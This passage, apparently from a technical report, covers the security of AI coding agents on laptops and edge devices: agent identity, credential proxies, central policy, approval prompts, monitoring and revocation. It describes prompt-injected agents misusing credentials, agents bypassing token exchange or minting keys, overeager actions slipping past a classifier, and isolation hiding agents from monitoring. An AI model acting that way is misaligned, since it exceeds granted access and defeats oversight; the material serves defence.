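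This would detect a swapped model or an altered prompt, but not a prompt injection. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has validated it, but an injection makes a validated model misbehave. Omega therefore also checks the agent's actions against a policy and records them in a log that shows any tampering. Omega needs server processors and graphics cards with special memory protection, which ordinary laptops lack. A laptop also cannot measure a model that runs on a provider's servers.

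A service should use an agent's identity to decide which limits to apply, not whether to trust a particular request. Those limits need to keep the possible harm acceptable even when an attacker is choosing the agent's actions.

### Delegating some of a user's rights

SPIFFE identifies a program but not the person it is working for. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* gives the example of an agent that must prove it is acting for Alice, with limited permissions, for thirty minutes. SPIFFE cannot express this. Teleport sells a product that fills the gap, but the standard does leave permissions to other systems.

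OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it sends with each request. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that identifies both the user and the agent.

Red Hat's demonstration, which is not a supported product, uses token exchange in a cluster:

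1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an open-source login server, and receives a token.
2. She asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document.
3. A proxy in front of the service that runs the agents intercepts her request and sends her token to Keycloak.
4. Keycloak returns a new token that names Alice and the agent.
5. The agent service sends the new token to the document service, which checks Keycloak's signature.
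6. A policy engine looks up the rights of both and allows only what they have in common.

In mathematical terms, the request receives the intersection of two sets:

rights of the request = rights of the user ∩ rights of the agent

Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments. Her rights therefore depend on which agent she uses:

| Agent | Documents the agent may read | Documents it may read for Alice |
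|---|---|---|
| `summarizer-tech` | Finance and engineering | Finance and engineering |
| `reviewer-ops` | Engineering and administration | Engineering |
| `summarizer-hr` | Human resources | None |

Under this rule, Alice cannot use the human resources agent to read files she isn't allowed to read, and `reviewer-ops` cannot read finance documents just because Alice can. A new agent has no rights until someone adds it to the policy, regardless of its name.

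The service or its policy engine has to enforce the intersection, because token exchange provides a token with the two names but doesn't apply the rule. Services must also agree on what the token's fields mean. Red Hat's example puts the agent in the subject field and Alice in the actor field. The published standard does the reverse, with the person whose rights are in use as the subject and the program using them as the actor. A service that follows the standard could misread the tokens in Red Hat's example.

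The exchange also depends on keeping Alice's original token away from the agent. In Red Hat's cluster, a separate proxy makes the exchange before the request reaches the agent service. On a laptop where Alice and the agent share an account, the original token may be in a file or a running program that the agent can read. The agent could then skip the exchange and use all of Alice's rights. To prevent this, the exchange must happen outside the agent's sandbox, and the sandbox must block access to the original token.

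Many services do not yet accept such tokens. Red Hat notes that Amazon's storage service, GitHub and Slack each require their own kind of credential, so a company still needs a gateway to translate the tokens. Consumer services have fewer options because they don't control the customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity.

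### Agent accounts on Windows

Windows can give a local agent an identity that other company systems can recognise. Microsoft has announced session isolation for its Execution Containers, in addition to process isolation, which runs an agent's code in the user's own environment. Windows creates a session when someone logs in, with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. With session isolation, the agent gets a separate session under a separate account.

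Windows attributes everything in the agent's session to its account, so the PC's records can show whether Alice or her agent changed a file. The account can have a local ID, which works only on that PC, or an identity in Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for company logins. With an Entra identity, a company can manage the agent's access centrally, as it does for employees, and can use Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to require isolation and set file rules.

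This comes close to workload identity in a cluster. It also protects against problems that a separate account alone might not prevent, such as an agent sending keystrokes to the user's applications or imitating a password window. Microsoft planned to support only sessions without an interactive desktop in the first release, which suits background jobs but not agents that operate graphical programs.

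The separation between the agent's identity and the user's ends when the agent uses someone else's login. If Alice gives the agent her GitHub token, Windows records its actions under the agent's account, but GitHub records them as Alice's. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it responds faster. Developers who follow that advice get file and network limits, but not the separate account that comes with session isolation.

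### Whether an agent should have its own identity

NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among the many technology companies that support separate agent identities, with narrow permissions and very fast revocation. Several of these companies sell identity services and would benefit from such a rule, but Enterprise Security Tech reports the same recommendation in government guidance on agents.

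There is a strong practical case for giving an agent credentials separate from its user's. If the agent misbehaves, the user's company can revoke its access without locking the user out. The agent can also have fewer rights than the user, and an investigator can tell their actions apart.

There are also good reasons for an agent to inherit its user's identity. An agent that helps Alice with her work needs many of the same files and services she uses, and someone would have to arrange access to each one for a separate identity. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, and NIST acknowledges that local deployment makes it hard to keep a central list of agents. Many websites offer only personal accounts. A separate identity can also increase risk if the agent collects permissions from several projects and then uses them for someone who should not have them.

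An agent cannot be held responsible for its mistakes. An expert quoted by Enterprise Security Tech recommends that every agent have a human owner who approves what it may do. Without an owner, giving the agent a separate identity would make the logs clearer, but nobody would be accountable for its actions.

Anthropic is undecided between the two approaches and suggests the answer may be a blend. Token exchange is one blend. Each request names both the agent and the user, so a service can limit the request to the rights they share. Token exchange is the better choice for companies whose services enforce that limit. A developer working alone can get much of the benefit by creating a separate token for the agent, limited to one project, instead of sharing a personal login. The service may still record the developer's name, but the developer can revoke the agent's token without changing their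 own login.

### The secrets in a home directory

A developer's home directory collects credentials for years, as each new tool saves its own login. Some of these credentials last much longer than the tokens in a cluster:

| Credential | How long it usually works | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | About an hour | The certificate and its private key |
| Cluster identity token | Minutes or hours | The token, which works only at the services it names |
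| Browser session cookie | Hours to weeks | Usually just the cookie |
| Service key in a settings file | Until someone cancels it | The key |
| Long-term cloud credentials | Until someone cancels them | The file that holds them |
| SSH key | Until someone removes it from the server | The key file, and its passphrase if it has one |

A cookie can be especially valuable because the website creates it after the user has logged in, so someone who copies it may not need the password or the code from the user's phone. NIST points out that service keys do not prove identity, since anyone who has one can use it, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

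Programs can exchange proof of their identity for temporary cloud access instead of storing a permanent key. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) describes this for automated software builds. A build job presents a SPIFFE token to Amazon, which checks it and returns short-lived credentials for one role. The example token is valid for an hour and only at Amazon's token service. A local agent could use the same exchange if the laptop had a trustworthy way to identify it.

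Someone can still steal a short-lived token and use it before it expires. According to SPIFFE's specification, if a token names two recipients, either can use it to impersonate the sender to the other. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by tying the token to a private key. The program has to sign each request with the key, so the token is useless without it. Teleport says a 2023 proposal to add DPoP to SPIFFE's tokens has still not gone through.

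A laptop's security chip could stop an attacker from copying that private key and using it on another machine. The attacker could still misuse the key on the laptop through an agent that has permission to request signatures from the chip.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. They are for organisations, but a developer can reduce the main risks before starting an agent. The most useful steps are to delete unused keys, replace permanent cloud credentials with temporary logins and block the agent from reading any credentials that remain.

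### Credential proxies and session tokens

An agent often doesn't need access to the credentials it uses. A credential proxy can run outside the sandbox, receive the agent's requests and add the credential before sending them on. The agent then has no credential to reveal if it follows an attacker's instructions.

In SideKernel, the proxy handles the login for Claude. When someone first starts Claude Code in the virtual machine, SideKernel asks for permission to read the existing login from the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The login then stays on the host, unless the user has not yet logged in on the Mac and does so inside the virtual machine. In that case, the virtual machine holds the credentials briefly, until SideKernel copies them to the Keychain and immediately deletes the originals.

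SideKernel's proxy does not yet protect other secrets, such as a database password or a GitHub token. Among the five tools that Prasakis compared, only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for such secrets. Three of the others, Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru, did not even have one for Claude's login. Users of these tools may have to put secrets inside the sandbox, where the agent can read them.

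SideKernel and Claude Code on the host share one login. The user logs in only once, but Anthropic's servers receive the same credentials from both. If the user suspects that an agent has misused the login, revoking it will probably disconnect Claude Code on the host too.

Claude Cowork avoids this problem by giving its virtual machine a session token with narrower rights than the user's own login. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting that login. An attacker might still steal the token from the virtual machine, but it would be much less useful to them than the user's credentials.

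The two methods work well together. A proxy can hold a session token instead of a permanent key, so the agent never has the token and the owner can cancel it separately. If a service supports neither, the closest substitute is a key the user creates for one task, with the fewest possible rights and an early expiry date.

### What a credential proxy cannot stop

A proxy keeps a credential secret from the agent but does not check how the agent uses it. Suppose Alice's proxy adds a GitHub token to her agent's requests, and the token allows changes to all her projects. An injected instruction could lead the agent to delete a branch or add malicious code. The proxy would add the token to those requests as it does to legitimate ones, and GitHub would accept them, even though the agent never had a copy of the token.

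Once an agent can use a credential, the credential's permissions matter more than where it is stored. An attacker who controls the agent cannot delete anything with a token that can only read one project. A proxy with rules specific to the service can add further limits, such as letting the agent propose changes but not merge them. Somebody has to write and maintain these rules for each service, which is one reason general-purpose proxies often check only a request's destination.

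An agent's credentials should never include the right to create other credentials. If the agent is allowed to create access keys, the service that issues them will send each new key back through the proxy, and the agent can read it. That key may work from anywhere and remain valid after the session ends.

The proxy also needs protection. It holds secrets that were previously spread across several programs, so one flaw could expose them all. If it accepts requests from any program on the machine, other software could use Alice's login through it. The proxy then has to identify the calling process, which raises the same problem as with SPIRE's helper if everything runs under Alice's account. A socket that only the sandbox can reach is more reliable.

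A proxy also doesn't help if the user gives a password directly to the agent. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that a server could also use this feature to collect credentials. The protocol advises against using it for sensitive information, but users may not know that. If an agent works through a proxy, users can follow the simple rule of never giving it a password, because it doesn't need one.

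### The NCCoE project and the IETF drafts

Work on common standards for agent identity is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems, proposed a project on the subject in February 2026. In the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority, how to record actions it takes for someone else, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol.

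The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By November, the NCCoE had published a summary of them but still described the demonstration as planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the original paper used "AI", and invites comments on a rolling basis.

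The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on several of the missing pieces:

| IETF work | What it adds | What a laptop still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | A workload token tied to a private key, and ways to use identities across different systems | A reliable way to decide which local process gets the token |
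| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for a company's login service to authorise access to other applications | A company login service, and a safe place for the user's login |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the user and permissions that follows a request through several services | Services that check the record and reduce the permissions at each step |

The IETF set up the WIMSE group in March 2024, and the SPIFFE project is now working to support the group's token. This should solve the problem of recipients reusing a token, but not that of an agent sharing its user's account.

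The first version of the NCCoE's project will focus on companies, because they have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Work on individuals' agents may follow. A company that manages its staff's laptops could therefore apply much of the eventual guidance. People who run agents on their own computers will have to rely on separate accounts, narrow tokens and whatever credential proxy their sandbox provides.

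## Central policy, approval and logging outside the cluster

In a cluster, one team writes the rules, and admission control checks every change at the API server before it takes effect. A laptop has no such checkpoint, so when a coding agent edits a file or starts a program, only that laptop handles the request. A login service can refuse requests from the agent, but it cannot control what the agent does to files on the laptop.

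Companies use several partial substitutes. Device management tools such as Microsoft Intune set and enforce configuration on staff machines, and locked settings stop users from loosening an agent's limits. An inventory lists the agents on each machine. Users make the remaining decisions through permission prompts.

### How a rule reaches a laptop

Suppose Alice's company decides that coding agents may change files only in project folders. The rule takes this path:

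1. An administrator writes the rule in the device management service and assigns it to a group of laptops.
2. Alice's laptop contacts the service from time to time and downloads the rule.
3. Management software on the laptop stores the rule where an ordinary user account cannot change it.
4. The agent or its sandbox reads the rule at start-up, and the operating system enforces it.
5. The laptop reports its state to the service, and the company's login service can refuse access from laptops that don't comply.

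Each laptop therefore enforces its own copy of the rule. A cluster's API server applies a new rule to the next request it receives, but an offline laptop keeps the old rule until it next contacts the service.

If Alice runs an agent on her own unmanaged computer, that computer never receives the rule. The company can still refuse logins from it, but this does not protect files she has already copied there.

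A user with administrator rights can edit the stored settings, remove the management software or run a modified copy of the agent. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a tool that checks a local agent's actions against a policy file and allows them, refuses them or asks the user. The paper does not claim that the tool stops malicious users with administrative access. In Aravind's tests, the tool made the expected decision on 13 of 14 tool calls. In the other case, it refused a deletion that it should have referred to the user. Each decision took about 0.2 milliseconds on average, so checking every action adds almost no delay. The policy file is in the user's home folder, so the tool suits people who want to limit their own agents better than companies that need to limit their staff.

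A rule that lists products by name misses any agent not on the list. Intune has a new policy for finding unapproved agents, and the example in *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Microsoft Ignite* (Microsoft, 2026) identifies applications by their MSI product codes, which belong to software packaged for Windows Installer. Many coding agents are installed through a developer's package manager or a script instead, so they have no such code. A short Python script that calls a model in a loop is also an agent, but it may appear in a list of programs only as Python.

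An older version of an agent may ignore a newer setting or apply an existing one differently. In Claude Code, for example, project settings could override a user's ban on unsandboxed retries before version 2.1.285. A company therefore needs to enforce a minimum version along with the settings.

### What Microsoft has shipped and what it has announced

Microsoft has the broadest set of controls for local agents, but many are still in preview. Agent 365, its service for registering and supervising AI agents, became generally available on 1 May 2026. At that point, Microsoft could detect only one local agent, OpenClaw, and only on Windows machines of customers in its early-access programme, Frontier (Microsoft, 2026). Those customers could also use Intune to block the common ways OpenClaw runs. *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* describes related preview settings that also restrict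 outgoing traffic.

Coverage then grew quickly. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), administrators could find 60 types of local agent by November, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft was increasing the number to 65. *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory for Better AI Visibility* lists what Intune records about each agent, including its publisher, where and how it was installed, and whether it is available to one user or everyone on the machine. Agent 365 also shows every device on which it has detected a given agent, according to Cloud Wars. If a product turns out to have a flaw, the company can then see which laptops need the fix.

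The table shows the situation after Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026. Defender is Microsoft's security software, and Conditional Access is the part of Entra that allows or blocks logins.

| Control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 registry | Lists a company's agents and their owners | Generally available |
| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | Limits an agent's access to files and the network | Generally available |
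| Learning and permissive mode | Shows what an agent does before the company enforces limits | Generally available |
| Defender runtime protection | Records or blocks malicious actions by supported agents | Generally available on Windows with one paid plan |
| Software compliance policy | Marks a PC with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, so that Conditional Access can cut it off | Public preview |
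| Intune policies for MXC | Let administrators set the file and network limits | Preview, reaching customers gradually |
| Separate labels for agent and user activity in Entra | Show whether a person or a local agent acted | Announced |

Companies have had to wait for some of these features. In June, Microsoft described Intune policies that would require MXC isolation. When MXC became generally available in October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the policies were still to come. Microsoft was rolling them out for supported agents in November. Microsoft also promised on Windows Blogs in October that Entra would soon help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's, and its *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still describes this feature in the future tense.

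In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Intune specialist Burgerhout (2026) reviews the announcements and advises administrators not to plan around features in private preview. Burgerhout likes the compliance policy because it extends a familiar method. Companies already use Intune and Conditional Access to cut off laptops with an outdated operating system or no disk encryption, and the policy adds unapproved agents as another reason. But Microsoft does not explain in its summary of the announcements how discovery works or what counts as an agent, and Burgerhout would test that first.

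The compliance policy also cuts off the employee. If Alice installs an unapproved agent, her laptop loses access to company services until she removes it. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) announces narrower controls that restrict a risky agent but leave the employee's access in place. These controls presumably depend on distinguishing the agent's activity from the employee's, which is difficult when both use the same account.

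Defender's runtime protection covers fewer agents than the inventory does. Microsoft started with Claude Code and GitHub's command-line Copilot. Burgerhout's November list has ten products. Six, including Claude Code and several versions of Copilot, have protection built for the agent itself. The other four, including OpenClaw and the ChatGPT desktop applications, have protection based on network traffic. A company may therefore be able to find an agent that Defender cannot yet monitor at runtime.

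Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, but that total is a poor measure of control over laptops because it includes agents that run on cloud platforms such as Salesforce and Amazon's AgentCore. Microsoft is automatically giving those cloud agents their own Entra identities and expects to finish in December. It can do this without changing the agents' code because each platform already keeps a record of its agents, whereas a laptop has no such record until Defender or Intune builds one.

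### Settings for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot

Companies that don't use Microsoft's tools can rely on the agents' own settings. An administrator can install a managed settings file for Claude Code that takes priority over user and project settings. Codex has a similar file that limits which sandbox and approval modes a user may choose. Both work on several operating systems, and any device management tool can distribute them. A user with administrator rights may still be able to change these files.

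GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's local sandbox in June 2026. Users turn it on with a command in each session, and it covers only the shell commands that Copilot starts. Companies can instead configure and enforce it through Intune or another device management tool, so protection doesn't depend on developers remembering the command.

Claude Cowork administrators can limit which folders users may share with the agent and decide which local tool servers may run. Both controls became more important after the redesign moved Cowork's file tools and tool servers to the host.

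MXC cannot yet apply one policy to all three coding agents. Millward lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that supported it in October, but Claude Code's support was still to come. A company whose developers use all three therefore has to write at least part of its policy twice and test each version separately.

### Evidence on human approval

Permission prompts are the local counterpart of the cluster's approval step. In Podala Narasimha's design, an engineer approves one risky call after seeing its exact arguments. On a laptop, the person approving an action is usually the one who wants the task finished, and approval requests come far more often.

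Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew.

Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the 93% figure alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic does not say how many approvals were mistakes.

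Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Many seem to have stopped checking each step and instead watch for signs that the agent has gone wrong. Anthropic warns that spotting these signs becomes harder as models write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

The sandbox cuts approval prompts by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 now sees about 16. Users have more time to consider each one, but nobody reviews the commands that run inside the sandbox without a prompt. The company therefore has to get the sandbox's rules right, because they now control most of the commands that users previously had to approve.

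Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a classifier model allows or blocks each proposed command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted.

The classifier is probably better than a tired user who approves almost everything, but it is not enough on its own, because a single missed action could delete a project or leak a password. The 17% figure measures overeager behaviour, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs against an attacker trying to fool it. Anthropic recommends using the classifier inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

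For people who cannot judge a shell command, Anthropic favours a fixed, always-on limit set by an administrator. Developers may need exceptions more often. Millward reports that agents using MXC will be able to explain when a limit blocks a task and, where the product supports it, request action from the user or an administrator. Sending requests to an administrator would restore some of the separation that a cluster has, but an administrator handling requests from thousands of laptops would soon face the same fatigue as the users.

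### How many people use a sandbox

In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 35 had never used a sandbox, 26 currently used one, and 7 had stopped. Six of those who had stopped said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

The 35 who had never used one could give several reasons:

| Reason | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of any good options | 11 |
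| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| Thought the agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Some people in this group may therefore have had a built-in sandbox running, so the survey does not measure how many agents run with no limits.

The sample was also informal and technical, because Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech.

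A better-designed sandbox will not help people who have never thought of using one. A company can solve that problem by turning the sandbox on for everyone, if the tool supports central control. SideKernel does not, because it has no central policy or logging. Docker Sandboxes, the most common choice among the survey's current users, has governance and auditing features.

### Isolation can hide an agent from security software

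Endpoint detection monitors a machine's processes and files for signs of attack. It can usually follow a command inside a shared-kernel sandbox, because the command is still a process on the host, but it cannot detect individual processes inside a virtual machine.

When companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked about this gap, Anthropic explained that the isolation used to contain Claude also blocked their security software. The virtual machine appears in endpoint detection tools as a single hypervisor process. A company that chooses this stronger isolation therefore loses some of its ability to detect an attack inside the virtual machine.

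Anthropic currently lets administrators collect Cowork's event logs in OTLP, a standard format for sending such data. The logs arrive after the events, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. An investigator can use them to help work out which files the agent opened, but not to stop an upload.

An attack that uses an approved service, as the Cowork leak did, can go unnoticed even in a complete log. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

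A company could install security software inside the virtual machine as well. This works poorly in products such as Docker Sandboxes, where the agent has administrator rights in the virtual machine and could switch the software off. A proxy or tool gateway on the host is harder to tamper with and can record network connections and tool calls as they happen, but it cannot record which files a program opens inside the virtual machine.

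Clusters have a similar problem when pods run in Kata's virtual machines, because monitoring software on the node cannot detect every process inside them. The platform team can compensate by adding monitoring to the pod's image and storing the logs elsewhere. On a laptop, the user may control the image, the host and the log storage.

Sending logs to a company account makes them more reliable as evidence, including for companies legally required to keep them, because a user cannot easily edit logs the company has already received. A user with administrator rights could still stop the software that sends them, so the company should treat an unexpected gap in a laptop's logs as a warning. Cloud Wars reports that Microsoft is extending Purview, its service for governing and auditing data, to GitHub's command-line Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw.

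AgentWall keeps a tamper-evident log, so a user can tell whether anyone has altered it. The log helps the user reconstruct what an agent did and why the policy allowed it. But if the only copy is on the laptop, someone with enough access can delete the whole log.

### Patching one cluster and thousands of laptops

When a sandbox has a flaw, a platform team can build a corrected image and use Kubernetes to replace the affected pods. A flaw in the host's kernel takes longer to fix, because the team has to move workloads off each node before updating or replacing it. In both cases, the team owns the machines, which are normally online, and can check that no old copies remain.

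Laptops may be asleep or in use when an update is ready. Microsoft describes a process in which staff evaluate each update, test it on a small group, monitor the results and enforce it across many kinds of device. Some machines have to wait because of compliance rules, approved maintenance times or software the business depends on. If a company with 5,000 laptops updates 98% of them within a week, 100 still have the flaw that the update fixes.

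ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed more than 1,000 flaws in November 2026, up from fewer than 100 in March. Companies now have more to test each month and more reason to install the fixes quickly.

The agent, its sandbox and any virtual machine have their own versions and need updating separately from the operating system. An update to macOS, for example, does not change SideKernel's pinned guest kernel. Ordinary patching tools may also miss old packages inside an image the user saved.

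Burgerhout lists a Microsoft feature, still in private preview, that would extend automatic updates from the applications an organization deployed to all Windows applications, including those users installed themselves. Intune also has an AI agent, in limited public preview, that plans and carries out updates for the most urgent flaws. These features could reduce the delay, but they can't update a laptop that is switched off.

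A company can reduce the danger by refusing laptops access if they run an outdated agent. To do this, it needs a reliable record of each version and a public notice that the old one is unsafe. The host-name flaw in Claude Code had no such notice.

### Stopping an agent that may be offline

Podala Narasimha's kill switch works because the platform team controls the agent's identity, its network and the machines it runs on.

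A company can use some of the same controls on a local agent. It can revoke the agent's login, block the laptop from company services or ask the model's provider to cancel the session. It can also use device management to block or remove the program, but this works only after the laptop receives the instruction.

The effect depends on what the agent needs:

| Situation | What revocation stops | What can continue |
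|---|---|---|
| Online, with a hosted model | New model requests, once the provider refuses them, and access to company services | Commands that are already running |
| Offline, with a hosted model | The agent has already lost its model | Commands that are already running |
| Offline, with a local model | Nothing on the laptop | The agent's work on local files |
| Back online after revocation | Services that check the login again | Any service that accepts an old token or a separate key |

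A fully local agent is the hardest to stop remotely, so the user has to stop the program or switch off the laptop. While the agent is offline, it cannot send data over the internet or misuse a cloud service, but it can still damage any file it has permission to change and may reach other devices on the local network.

When the laptop reconnects, the agent may contact a service before the laptop receives the instruction to block it. An access token may also remain valid until it expires, even if the company has revoked the login that produced it. If the agent has copied an SSH key or a GitHub token, the company must cancel each one separately, because disabling Alice's company account might not affect them.

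Short-lived credentials solve part of this problem because they expire without anyone contacting the laptop. If an agent's token lasts an hour and the laptop has been offline for a day, the agent has to request a new one when it reconnects, and the login service can refuse. The company should therefore avoid giving local agents permanent keys. It should also practise revoking access on an offline laptop and check which services the agent can still use afterwards.

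## Edge devices and phones

An edge device is a computer that sits where the physical work happens, such as a gateway in a factory, a server in a shop or the controller of a robot. Its link to the company may fail for hours. An offline laptop usually has a user nearby who can stop its agent, but an edge device often does not. Phones differ from laptops because Apple and Google already run every app in a sandbox that the user cannot switch off.

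### Kubernetes on small machines

An agent on a gateway in a food warehouse might read temperature sensors, adjust the cooling units and report faults to head office, using a model that runs on a server in the same building. If the company wants to limit this agent as it limits those in its cloud cluster, a small Kubernetes distribution provides most of the same mechanisms.

K3s packages the Kubernetes control software as a single program. It includes a container runtime and a network policy controller, so the operator can restrict the agent's traffic without a separate plugin to enforce the rules. Pods still share the device's kernel by default.

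If a warehouse has its own K3s server, a broken internet link cuts head office off from the cluster, but the API server on site still checks every change, and local staff with the right permissions can still stop a pod.

KubeEdge keeps the control software in the cloud and runs a smaller program, EdgeCore, on each device. EdgeCore uses about 70 MB of memory, according to the KubeEdge project. It saves its instructions in a local database and works from that copy when the link fails. According to Giant Swarm's *Kubernetes at the Edge*, KubeEdge benchmarks have reached 100,000 edge nodes in one cluster. A company could manage the agents in all its shops from one place, but only while the shops are online.

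### What happens when the link fails

AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* describes a network outage on EKS Hybrid Nodes, a customer's own machines attached to a cluster in Amazon's cloud. Pods on a disconnected node keep running, normally under the rules the node already has. Nobody can change or remove them through the cluster until the node reconnects.

The cluster's records can be misleading while nodes are disconnected. If only a minority of nodes lose contact, Kubernetes waits 5 minutes and 40 seconds, marks their pods for removal and starts replacements elsewhere. The old pods appear as "Terminating" but are still running, so an operator could think an agent has stopped when both it and its replacement are issuing commands.

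An EKS node that restarts offline does not start its pods, because it must first get its assignments from the API server. KubeEdge can start pods from its saved copy. This keeps the warehouse working after a power cut, but it also restarts an agent that head office has tried to remove.

Someone on site may be able to fix an offline device. Alibaba Cloud's *Maintain offline edge nodes with edgeadm* describes a tool that can roll back a faulty program or replace a compromised secret. The cloud's version overwrites these changes when the device reconnects, so head office has to make the same correction in the cloud before then.

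Logs stay on the device until it reconnects, and storage may run out first. For example, if an operator turns on log rotation, SPIRE's helper by default keeps seven old files of about 100 MB each and deletes anything older. In a long outage, the device could delete the record of how an incident began.

### A one-hour certificate and a day offline

The warehouse agent has to identify itself to the cooling controller, even though both are in the same building. Suppose it uses a SPIFFE certificate that lasts an hour, the default in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The link to the SPIRE server in the cloud fails at 9:00 on Monday and returns at 9:00 on Tuesday.

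SPIRE's helper renews certificates halfway through their lifetime, so this one has between 30 and 60 minutes left when the link fails. The controller starts rejecting the agent's commands by 10:00, and the agent cannot adjust the cooling again until Tuesday.

The company could accept a longer-lived certificate instead. SPIRE has a setting called the availability target, which is the length of outage that certificates should survive. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* gives a minimum target of 24 hours and requires the certificate to last at least 12 hours longer:

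certificate lifetime ≥ 24 hours + 12 hours = 36 hours

The helper then renews the certificate when 24 hours remain, so the agent can work through the whole outage. The company also has to extend the life of the server's signing key, which lasts 24 hours by default, because a certificate should not outlast the authority that signed it.

Suppose head office learns just after 9:00 on Monday that an attacker controls the agent, so it bans the gateway. SPIRE does not let a banned machine prove its identity again, but news of the ban cannot reach the warehouse. The controller checks only the certificate's signature and expiry date, so it accepts the agent's commands until the certificate expires.

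| | One-hour certificate | 36-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Time left when the link fails | 30 to 60 minutes | 24 to 36 hours |
| Time without access during the outage | 23 to 23.5 hours | None |
| Latest time a revoked agent can use it | 10:00 on Monday | 21:00 on Tuesday |

With the longer certificate, the attacker might still have access 12 hours after the link returns. The company could shorten this period by having the controller check a list of banned devices whenever it is online.

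SPIRE can set a different certificate lifetime for each registered program, so the company could give the part of the agent that reads temperatures a 36-hour certificate and the part that changes them a one-hour certificate. During an outage, the agent could still warn local staff about a fault but would soon lose the ability to act on it.

Another option is to run a second SPIRE server in the warehouse, authorized by the one in the cloud. It could issue one-hour certificates throughout the outage, and local staff could revoke them. However, the warehouse would then hold a signing key, which is much more useful to a thief than one agent's certificate.

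SPIRE's JWT tokens last five minutes by default, and the availability target does not affect them. If an outage is very long, the device's list of trusted signing keys also goes out of date, and the device can no longer verify the SPIRE server. By default, somebody then has to restore the connection by hand.

The credentials that connect a device to its control software vary even more in how long they last. K3s certificates last 365 days, and KubeEdge's last a year by default. Some certificates in MicroShift, Red Hat's small Kubernetes distribution, last ten years, including one for the system administrator, according to Red Hat's *Security certificate lifetime*. These lifetimes suit devices that are hard to reach, but someone who copies a certificate can use it for a long time unless the operator replaces the keys behind it.

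Amazon's hybrid nodes are at the other extreme. AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* describes two credential services, one that issues credentials for exactly an hour and another that allows up to 12 hours. After an outage, a node on the first service may take up to 30 minutes to get new credentials, and it cannot reconnect to the cluster until it has them. In the warehouse, an order to remove the agent might therefore not arrive until 9:30 on Tuesday.

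### When someone can pick up the device

A cloud provider controls who enters its data centres, but anyone who works in a warehouse may be able to reach an edge gateway installed there. EdgeX Foundry's *Threat Model*, written for an open-source edge framework, assumes an attacker may be able to copy a device's disk. The Kubernetes IoT Edge Working Group's *Edge Security Challenges Whitepaper* also warns about USB ports, disk connectors and the debugging interfaces on circuit boards.

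Secure boot makes it harder to replace the device's software. At start-up, the device checks the signature on each piece of software before running it and refuses to run anything that has been altered. This does not fix flaws in correctly signed software.

Disk encryption stops someone who removes the disk from reading it. A phone can require its owner's passcode before unlocking its data, but a gateway has to restart after a power cut with nobody there. The gateway's security chip therefore usually releases the key automatically if the start-up software is unchanged. If a thief takes the whole gateway, the disk will unlock when they switch it on.

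A device can use the same chip to prove its identity to a SPIRE server. If SPIRE's helper saves the private key for the device's certificates on disk, anyone who copies the unencrypted disk also copies the device's identity. The helper can keep the key only in memory, but it must then prove its identity again after every restart. A device that loses power while its link is down therefore has no identity until it can reach the server.

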